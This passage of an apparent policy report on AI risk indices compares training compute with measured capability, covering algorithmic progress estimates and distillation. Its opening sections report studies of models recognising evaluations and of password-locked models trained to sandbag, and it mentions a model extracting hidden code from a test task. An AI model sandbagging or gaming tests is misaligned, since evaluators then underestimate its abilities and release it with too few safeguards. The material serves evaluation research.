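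Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

These figures show that models can often recognise a test when asked to look for one, but not that they notice unprompted or lower their scores when they do. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, assuming the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not test. Their real-use transcripts came from public sources and may differ from the traffic developers see. *Evaluation awareness* may also be too broad a term. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*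 (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One team of researchers, the red team, prepared five versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Each of these two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with the password, to show that it still had the ability. The other three had no hidden ability, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the evaluators.

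A second team, the blue team, had to work out which models were sandbagging. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

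Training was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A sandbagging model performed at its full level after the researchers trained it on one correct answer to a test question. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a risk index than for an investigator, because the analyst needs to know what a model can do after a serious attempt to draw out its ability, whatever held it back before.

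The remedy may not work as well elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms in pursuit of a goal. Their study had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, and its tests had clear correct answers. The demonstrations came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but evaluators of the most capable model in the world would have to write their own. Training on questions from a different test failed to restore the hidden ability, so evaluators would need a correct answer for the task they were worried about.

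### Why errors in one direction matter more

Weak harnesses, low reasoning effort and deliberate underperformance all reduce scores, as do safeguards that make a model refuse tasks it could complete. Scores can be too high if developers train a model towards particular benchmarks or publish only its best results, or if the model saw the test questions during training.

Random error is easier to handle than any of these. Suppose a model in the running example scores C = 150, which implies a success probability of 2%. If the true value is equally likely to be 145 or 155, the probability is either 0.7% or 5.3%, which averages 3%. An analyst who knows the size of the error can calculate this average and use it. But if the test always reads 5 points too low, the true probability is 5.3%, and repeating the test or adding questions will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong score of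 150.

A constant error would do little harm to an index. If every score were 5 points too low, including those of the models used to fit the curve, the constant a would absorb the difference and the predicted probabilities would be right. An error is dangerous when it grows between the models used for fitting and the new one. Li and colleagues' finding that newer models were better at recognising tests is worrying for this reason. If models ever began to underperform on tests they recognised, the most capable ones might do so most successfully, and the curve would flatten where the risk was rising.

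Errors in a score also have unequal consequences. If the score is too high, a developer may add safeguards the model doesn't need, which costs money and makes the model less useful, whereas a score that is too low may lead the developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

### What an outsider needs to check a score

An outsider can check training compute from records alone, but to check a capability score, they have to rerun the test or watch someone else run it. That requires access to the model, a protocol that fixes the harness and the scoring rules, and tasks that the model hasn't seen.

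Evaluators often need more than ordinary customer access, because a model's safeguards may block the tasks they most want to test. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version described as "railfree", and to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

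Skilled testers are scarce as well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, because its capacity is limited, the organisation may publish measurements some time after a model's release or skip the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends legal protection for outside evaluators. This protection would let more people do this work without a developer's permission, but it would not give them a version of the model without safeguards.

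If a developer can train on a test's questions, a high score may reflect memory. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are sound. Faulty questions do occur, as they did in FrontierMath. Secrecy can also fail during the test, as it did when Sol extracted the hidden code from METR's task.

Outsiders can check a model's capability more easily than its training compute. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, and others can repeat the test for as long as the model remains available. The developer may never release the records needed to establish its training compute. Epoch AI calculates the ECI from benchmark results alone, so it can place a closed model on the scale even if the developer has disclosed nothing about its training. This requires results from enough benchmarks, although researchers also try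 to forecast scores before training.

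## Algorithmic efficiency and the drifting link between compute and capability

The argument for training compute assumes that compute tracks capability. Suppose a model's capability is C = α + β log10 F + γt + u, where F is training compute, t is time, γt is the gain in capability at a given compute as methods improve, and u is the residual that separates models of the same period. The assumption holds only if the compute term, β log10 F, outweighs γt and u, or if an analyst can predict both of them.

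### How much models of one period differ

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, collected examples of small language models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. But training compute (6 × N × D) depends on both the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, so a small model trained on enough text can still use a lot of compute.

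Mertens and colleagues compared compute directly. Most of the scores for their 809 models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested openly available models uniformly until March 2025. They gathered the token counts by hand from developers' publications. For 16 models, they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai and consider those estimates quite uncertain.

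They then used a Shapley decomposition to find what drives the differences in scores. This method averages how much each variable improves the fit across every possible order of adding the variables. Training compute explained 32% of the variation, the developer 14% and the release period about 7%. The other 47% came from differences between individual models that the regression could not explain. Among the ten major developers alone, compute explained 45%.

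The regression also gives each developer a compute factor, which is how many times more compute a typical small developer would need to reach the same score. If being a particular developer adds ν to the log-odds of a score, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, then

compute factor = 10^(ν/0.79)

DeepSeek's ν of 0.28 gives a factor of 2.3, and Microsoft's ν of about 1.4 gives 60.5. Some of these factors are very imprecise. DeepSeek's effect is not statistically significant. OpenAI's ν of 0.81 corresponds to a factor of about 10, but its standard error is 0.69, so the data aren't enough to tell whether OpenAI trains more efficiently than a small developer, and the same is true of Anthropic.

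An analyst can include reliable factors in the curve. The differences among one developer's own models, which make up the 41-fold gap in efficiency, are harder to predict. A company can therefore train two models in the same months and get very different capability per unit of compute.

Compute varied even more, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. The 41-fold gap in efficiency is between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If efficiency is log-normally distributed, the gap between the 95th and 5th is about 120-fold, or 2.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.1 for compute. On this logarithmic scale, compute's effect on scores was therefore only about 1.5 times that of the unexplained differences in efficiency.

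The gap may be wider for narrow skills. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard math problems, models at the 90th percentile were 186 times as efficient as those at the 10th. They suspect that some developers trained specifically for math. In the running example, a 186-fold spread would put the success probability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP between 0.2% and 16%. Many hazardous capabilities are also narrow skills, so the math result may be a better guide to them than the broader test.

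### Compute at the frontier and below it

Compute matters more for the best models. In the study's first period, Llama 2 70B had the top score on MMLU-Pro, 30% after a correction for guessing. In the last period, GPT-4.5 had the top score, 85%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 of this to additional compute, 0.7 to progress that all developers shared and 0.3 to the change of developer. The remaining effect was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. They conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

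This conclusion depends on the slope and on the compute figure for GPT-4.5. The study puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. This figure appears to be an outside estimate and may be too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a GPT-5 that continued OpenAI's earlier trend would have used 10^27 FLOP in pre-training, and GPT-4.5 was supposed to be a smaller step. When Mertens and colleagues left out the 16 uncertain models, scale remained the main driver of frontier performance, but the exclusion also removed several of the largest proprietary models.

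The slope is a more serious problem for an index, because 0.79 is an average over models of all sizes. When the researchers split the major developers' models at the median training compute, a tenfold increase added 1.10 to the log-odds in the lower half and only 0.47 in the upper half. On the lower slope, compute would still account for most of the jump from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, about 1.7 of 2.5. But a risk curve fitted mainly to small models would overstate the effect of the next tenfold increase on a large one.

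Efficiency matters much more below the frontier. Google's Flan UL2 reached a corrected score of 15% in early 2023 with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftyfold reduction in compute. Including models from small developers raises the reduction to close to 8,000-fold. Some of it may come from learning from larger models, whose training compute isn't counted.

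Compute could therefore be a more reliable index for modeling the risk from the largest developers' newest systems than for modeling what criminals can do with cheap systems. Mertens and colleagues warn that falling costs can make misuse easier, though not necessarily with the most advanced technology.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. With the ten excluded models added, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The omission matters more now than it did for most of their sample, because every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model.

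According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later stages. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train reasoning models that made those later stages far more productive. Tripling the compute for them then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, at a small fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training.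 Epoch AI describes these figures as rough because the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could have tried the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, that would have taken more experiments, more training data and more time than the company had while its competitors were gaining on it. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

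A compute index would rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 used more training compute. Ho and colleagues' capability scores put GPT-5 ahead by 0.56 units, about as much as the best models gain in a year. If performance on a harmful task rises with general capability, the compute index would show risk falling from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 when it had actually risen.

Epoch AI expected this reversal to be temporary. Developers can expand the later stages very quickly only while those stages are a small part of the total, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. But the same essay describes a longer-lasting mismatch, in which the developers with the largest training runs often did not have the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about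 fivefold a year, which would make them more than 50 times as large by the end.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute, and algorithmic progress is its growth over time. Researchers usually measure this growth by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, the effective compute of a model trained t years after a reference date is

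F_eff = F × g^t

For example, if g is 3, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in year 2 is equivalent to one of 9 × 10^26 FLOP in year 0. Some developers' safety frameworks have used growth in effective compute to trigger new tests.

Effective compute combines two terms of the earlier equation:

C = α + β log10 F_eff + u, where γ = β log10 g

In the running example β is 10 points, so a threefold annual gain adds 4.8 points of capability each year at constant compute.

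The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because the measured gains include better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers "software progress" for this reason. It also points out that effective compute is limited as a concept, because training on a stronger model's outputs can save a developer compute but does not help anyone reach a capability that no model has yet.

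### Estimates of the rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) provides the estimate that later studies start from. It covers about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and measures capability by how well each model predicted the next word in standard texts. The method starts from a scaling law, a formula in which prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters and training tokens. It then lets each parameter and token count for more every year and finds the annual increase that best fits the data. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 3 each year (1.8 to 5.3).

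The *Rosetta Stone* study by Ho and colleagues (2025) replaced prediction error with the capability index. It had to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, which is difficult because both grew at the same time. The researchers therefore looked at three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data at different scales, so the differences in capability could show the effect of compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They then applied this slope to the best models of each date, leaving out those they knew to be distilled, and found that capability at constant compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The annual saving in compute is therefore

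e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Across the three families, the estimates and their uncertainty ranged from 1 to 50 times a year.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it identifies the models that reached the score with the least compute up to that date and fits a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a score falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60, but the author chose the weights by judgement. After considering other evidence, the author settled on a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

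In the full version of its post, MIRI checks the result against two models from the Chinese developer Qwen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall 40-fold in a year.

Other evidence mostly falls between these estimates. The time effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression imply a 7.5-fold gain between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the average gain is roughly 3.5 times a year, excluding any advantage that a developer kept to itself. But the whole gain appears between the first and second periods, so a steady annual rate may be a poor description. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as guessing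 about 4 times a year in 2025. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and its author says the number might change from one day to the next.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies count different kinds of improvement. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the methods that made GPT-5 possible. MIRI's estimate includes them, along with efficiency that developers gained by learning from stronger models. It also uses each reasoning model's score at the highest effort setting without counting the extra compute this takes, so recent models appear to need less compute than they do.

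The estimates also measure different kinds of progress. MIRI measures catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Estimates of frontier progress measure how much better the best possible model would get if compute stayed constant. Catch-up is probably faster, because followers know the goal is achievable and can often use the leader's outputs. MIRI's figures are therefore more relevant to how quickly a dangerous capability spreads than to how dangerous the next frontier model will be.

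Results also depend heavily on the capability level a researcher chooses. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why, using image recognition as an example. Older methods can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. Older methods might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, so the saving looks huge. MIRI's individual trend lines show the required compute falling by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold per year. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less, a drop too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress.

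A critic commenting on MIRI's post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were responsible for the high average. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Their forecasts for the following year ended up similar, with the critic expecting a fall of about 13-fold and the author about 20-fold.

The statistical studies avoid drawing trend lines through a few record-setting models, but they need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, but Mertens and colleagues' results contradict this. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the study's growth rate too high by as much as a factor of nine. The 2025 study depends on 12 Llama models for its slope. Its estimate is a factor of 4 a year using the slope of the Llama 2 family alone, and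 a factor of 20 using that of Llama 3.1.

All these methods except MIRI's separate lines also assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions had made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, as the 2024 estimate implies. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and undid individual improvements to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, compared with the 21.7 times suggested by multiplying the separate savings.

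The researchers then trained both designs at several scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 compute levels and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88% of that gain: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save proportionally more compute in larger runs.

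If this is right, some of the apparent progress over time comes from the growth of compute, which moved developers into the range where these two changes help most. In the equation, β has risen along with the level of the curve. An analyst who corrected every model by the same annual factor would therefore overrate small training runs and underrate the largest.

However, the experiments were small, and Epoch AI notes that the result for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also mainly tested changes in design, and Epoch AI suspects that better training data accounts for much of the progress. That could explain why Mertens and colleagues found the largest savings among small models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found them in large runs. The released models that Mertens and colleagues studied differ in data as well as design, and good data can make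 a small model much better.

### What the drift does to a risk parameter

In the running example, an attempt with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP in year 0 succeeds 2% of the time. The table shows what happens if an otherwise average model is trained with the same compute a year later.

| Source of the rate | Annual fall in compute for a fixed capability | Time for a tenfold fall | Capability gained in a year at constant compute | p after one year |
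|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.8 points | 5% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 7.8 points | 9% |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 0.8 years | 12.0 points | 18% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 0.6 years | 17.8 points | 42% |

At the sixfold rate, capability rises by 7.8 points (log10 6 is 0.78), which adds 1.56 to the log-odds. The odds rise from 0.020 to 0.097, which corresponds to a probability of 9%. An analyst still using the old curve would predict 2%.

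The last two rows probably exaggerate what would happen at the frontier, since they apply a catch-up rate to a model that may have no stronger one to learn from. They are more realistic for a developer catching up with an existing model. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of what the model in the example used. Another developer could match that model with 10^25 FLOP after about two years at the threefold rate, or after seven months at the 60-fold rate.

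Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that a government relying on a compute threshold to prevent dangerous models would have to keep lowering it. Lower thresholds require monitoring smaller groups of chips, and Barnett expects the approach to become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Replies to the drift

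Pilz, Heim and Brown reply that the largest training runs benefit from the same algorithmic progress. A developer with ten times as much compute as its rivals can use the new methods too, so it should stay ahead and reach dangerous capabilities first. Gundlach and colleagues give this argument some support, since they find that progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with smaller budgets. GPT-5 is evidence against the argument, as are the many leading models that used far less compute than the largest runs of their time.

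Even if the ranking holds, it only helps with thresholds. In the running example, models trained with 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP start with success probabilities of 0.3% and 2%. After a year at the sixfold rate, new models trained with the same amounts of compute have probabilities of 1.3% and 9%. The model trained with more compute is still more dangerous, but the old curve underestimates the risk from both by a factor of more than four.

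Hooker recommends that thresholds adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and that regulators combine compute with other measures. A percentile would keep the number of models under scrutiny manageable as compute grows, but it has the same limitation, because an analyst could not estimate from it how likely an attack using any of those models is to succeed.

Another reply is that finding better algorithms takes compute, so the drift depends on a resource that governments can monitor. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

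Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in the original papers. Among the innovations that needed significant compute, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

In the same data, some of the most important discoveries took little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at the capacity of eight H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea holds up at scale, so developers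 used more compute than the figures include, though researchers with limited compute could probably have managed with less.

This reply matters to a risk model mainly in forecasting. An analyst might expect the drift to slow if governments restricted compute, but unless they do, the analyst has to account for the drift as it is.

The most useful reply is that the index can include the date. Replacing F with F_eff removes the average drift but makes the result depend on an uncertain rate. Taken at face value, the 2025 study's range of 1 to 50 times a year gives a success probability of 2% to 38% after one year.

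That range overstates the problem, because it varies the rate while keeping the running example's slope at 10 points. In the study, the rate and the slope are linked. If compute adds little capability, better methods must have contributed more, and each improvement in methods then saves more compute. Llama 3.1 has the flattest slope and gives an annual compute saving of 20 times, compared with 4 times for Llama 2. But the capability gained each year at constant compute, which is what matters for estimating p, differs much less, at 0.40 and 0.26 units.

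The gain can be converted into ECI points by comparing GPT-5 with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are 0.84 units apart in the study's results and 20 points apart on the ECI. On this conversion, the average Llama slope is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the invented slope of 10. The study's full range for the annual gain, 0.1 to 0.5 units, becomes about 2 to 12 points, which puts p after one year between 3% and 18%. An analyst should therefore estimate the slope and the annual gain from the same data, rather than combine a slope from one study with an efficiency factor from another.

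The remaining uncertainty grows with the time since the last calibration. After two years, the threefold rate gives a success probability of 12% and the sixfold rate gives 31%. Frequent recalibration keeps the gap between these estimates small, but it requires test results from recent models, so even a date-corrected compute index depends on measuring capability. Recalibration also corrects only for average progress, so the residual u remains.

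## Distillation and other models derived from stronger ones

Recalibration does not correct the residual u, which distillation can make very large. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but a count of the student's own training compute does not include it.

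### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. In ordinary training, the loss at each step is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. In distillation, the teacher reads the same text, and its probabilities take the place of the single correct token:

loss = −Σ p_T(a) ln p_S(a)

The sum runs over all possible tokens a, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The teacher gives 50% to "mat", 30% to "floor" and 20% to "sofa", while the student gives them 40%, 20% and 40%. The loss is 1.12, and it would fall to its minimum of 1.03 if the student matched the teacher. Ordinary training on a sentence that ends in "mat" would only train the student to predict "mat". The teacher's probabilities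 also show that the student should give a higher probability to "floor" and a lower one to "sofa".

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers disagree about why distillation helps. It lists several model families that improved through distillation, including Gemma and Minitron, but also one study in which distilled models performed worse than those trained without it.

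A developer can get these probabilities from its own models and from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies that sell access to a closed model mostly return only text. Partly for that reason, many developers now use a simpler method. They have the teacher write answers and then fine-tune the student on them as if they were ordinary text. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the answers can include its reasoning trace, the written steps it takes before answering, so the student learns how to work through a problem as well as the solution.

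### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the first prominent example in January 2025. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, R1, and six smaller student models. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer many problems several times each, and kept about 600,000 answers that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks. It then fine-tuned existing open Qwen and Llama models on the whole set for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning.

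The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved on average in a single attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
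| Qwen 32B, student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B, student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The two Qwen 32B models give the clearest comparison because DeepSeek started both from the same base model. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and trained the other to imitate R1. The model that imitated R1 scored higher, by 1.1 in log-odds on AIME and by 0.7 on LiveCodeBench.

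The fine-tuning took very little compute. The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in all, so two or three passes come to between 9 and 13 billion tokens. If Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens, as it did the 405B version, DeepSeek's fine-tuning added less than 0.1% to the student's training compute. In the running example, that raises the predicted capability by less than 0.004 points.

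The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that applying reinforcement learning to these students after distillation brought significant further gains, which DeepSeek left for others to explore. Anyone who downloads a student can add this training, so a test of the released weights may understate what a determined user could get from them.

### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation on output probabilities in controlled experiments. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss in predicting ordinary text:

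L_S = L_T + h × (A/N^x + B/D^y)^z

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens on which it learns from the teacher. A, B, x, y and z are fitted constants. The factor h depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

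Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so the formula leaves them out. Two teachers that predict text equally well therefore produce equally good students, however much compute each one took to train. Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse because the student can no longer imitate it well, an effect known as the capacity gap.

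Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, ordinary training always gave a better model of the same size for the same total compute. Even when they didn't count it, ordinary training matched distillation once the student was trained with enough compute.

These results concern prediction loss on English web text, for students that learned from a teacher throughout training. DeepSeek's students learned from a teacher only at the end, by imitating written answers, so the formula can't predict their scores. The formula is still useful for thinking about whose compute to count.

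### Whose compute to count

An analyst who places a student on a compute index could count only the student's training, add the cost of generating the teacher's outputs, or add the teacher's training as well. Busbridge and colleagues write the total cost as a sum of these parts, with switches that turn the teacher's share on or off. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each token read, the sum is roughly

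F ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

Here N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they were trained on. The middle term is the compute used to run the teacher. Dividing it by the first term gives N_T/(3N_S), so running a teacher three times the size of the student takes as much compute as training the student.

In the running example, suppose a student model uses 10^24 FLOP for its own training and learns throughout from the model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which has ten times as many parameters. Suppose also that tests put the student at C = 145.

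| What the analyst counts | Compute | Predicted C | Predicted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 0.04% |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 136 | 0.13% |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP | 150 | 2% |
| Nothing, because the analyst tests the student | Not needed | 145 (measured) | 0.7% |

Counting only the student's own training underestimates the success probability by a factor of about twenty, while adding the teacher's training overestimates it almost threefold. The second error is smaller, but its size depends on the invented score of 145. Adding the teacher's training also gives practically the same prediction for a weaker student of the same teacher. For example, a student trained on 10^22 FLOP would also have C = 150. Students of the same teacher can differ widely in capability, and DeepSeek's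 range from 28.9% to 72.6% on AIME.

The compute used to generate the outputs matters less when the student only imitates written answers. DeepSeek reports that it used 5,000 hours of chip time to create its training examples. Even at an H100's peak speed, that would be 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2% of what Llama 8B's original training would have taken on the assumption above.

How well each count works in practice depends on who owns the teacher.

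When the teacher and student belong to the same company, the developer knows all three terms and can calculate any of the totals. It could do better by predicting the student's capability from the student's own compute and the teacher's test scores, because a teacher affects its student through how capable it is. This forecast would be available before the student exists, but it would not be a pure compute index.

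When a developer trains a student model on outputs collected through the interface of a rival's model, it knows how many tokens it collected but not the size of the teacher, so it can only guess how much compute it took to generate them. It knows even less about the teacher's training compute. Outsiders may not know that there was a teacher. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reported compute lacks independent checks, including when developers use distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

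When the student is a fine-tuned open-weight model, even its own training compute is ambiguous. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Llama 8B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and an index based on that figure alone would put the student at C = 97, far below the model it started from. The analyst has to include the original training, as the European Commission does. But the original model may itself have learned from a teacher, and that teacher from another, and the definition of training compute doesn't specify how far back to count.

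Legal definitions offer little help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, which leaves out fine-tuning and the compute used to train the teacher. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, over 5,000 times what DeepSeek's largest student model needed. New York removed a clause on distilled models from its law.

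Compressed models raise a related problem. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning deletes the weights that matter least. Both reduce the resources needed to run a model, often with little loss of performance. The compressed copy results from the same training compute as the original, so F should stay the same. An outsider who sees only the pruned model and applies 6 × N × D to its remaining parameters will underestimate F.

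For a risk model, the most defensible choice is to count the compute used to train the student, including any weights it started from, and to treat the teacher's contribution as part of u. That keeps F well defined, but the analyst then has to test the student to learn u. The analyst could instead estimate an average u across students, but individual students would vary widely around it, and it would be of little use unless developers disclosed their teachers.

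### What passes to the student

Student models learn best what their teacher's examples cover. In DeepSeek's training set for its students, mathematics and programming account for 75% of the examples and, because those answers are long, 92% of the tokens. Only about 1% of the examples concern other science. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but fell far behind it on science questions and programming. Part of its lead in mathematics came from its base model, a version of Qwen that Qwen's developer had already specialised in the subject.

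Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, a page of benchmark results, extends the comparison to tests further from DeepSeek's training examples:

| Benchmark | Qwen 32B, student | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 56% | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 64% | 55% |
| LiveBench, a mixture of tasks | 46% | 59% |
| BALROG, games | 20% | 33% |

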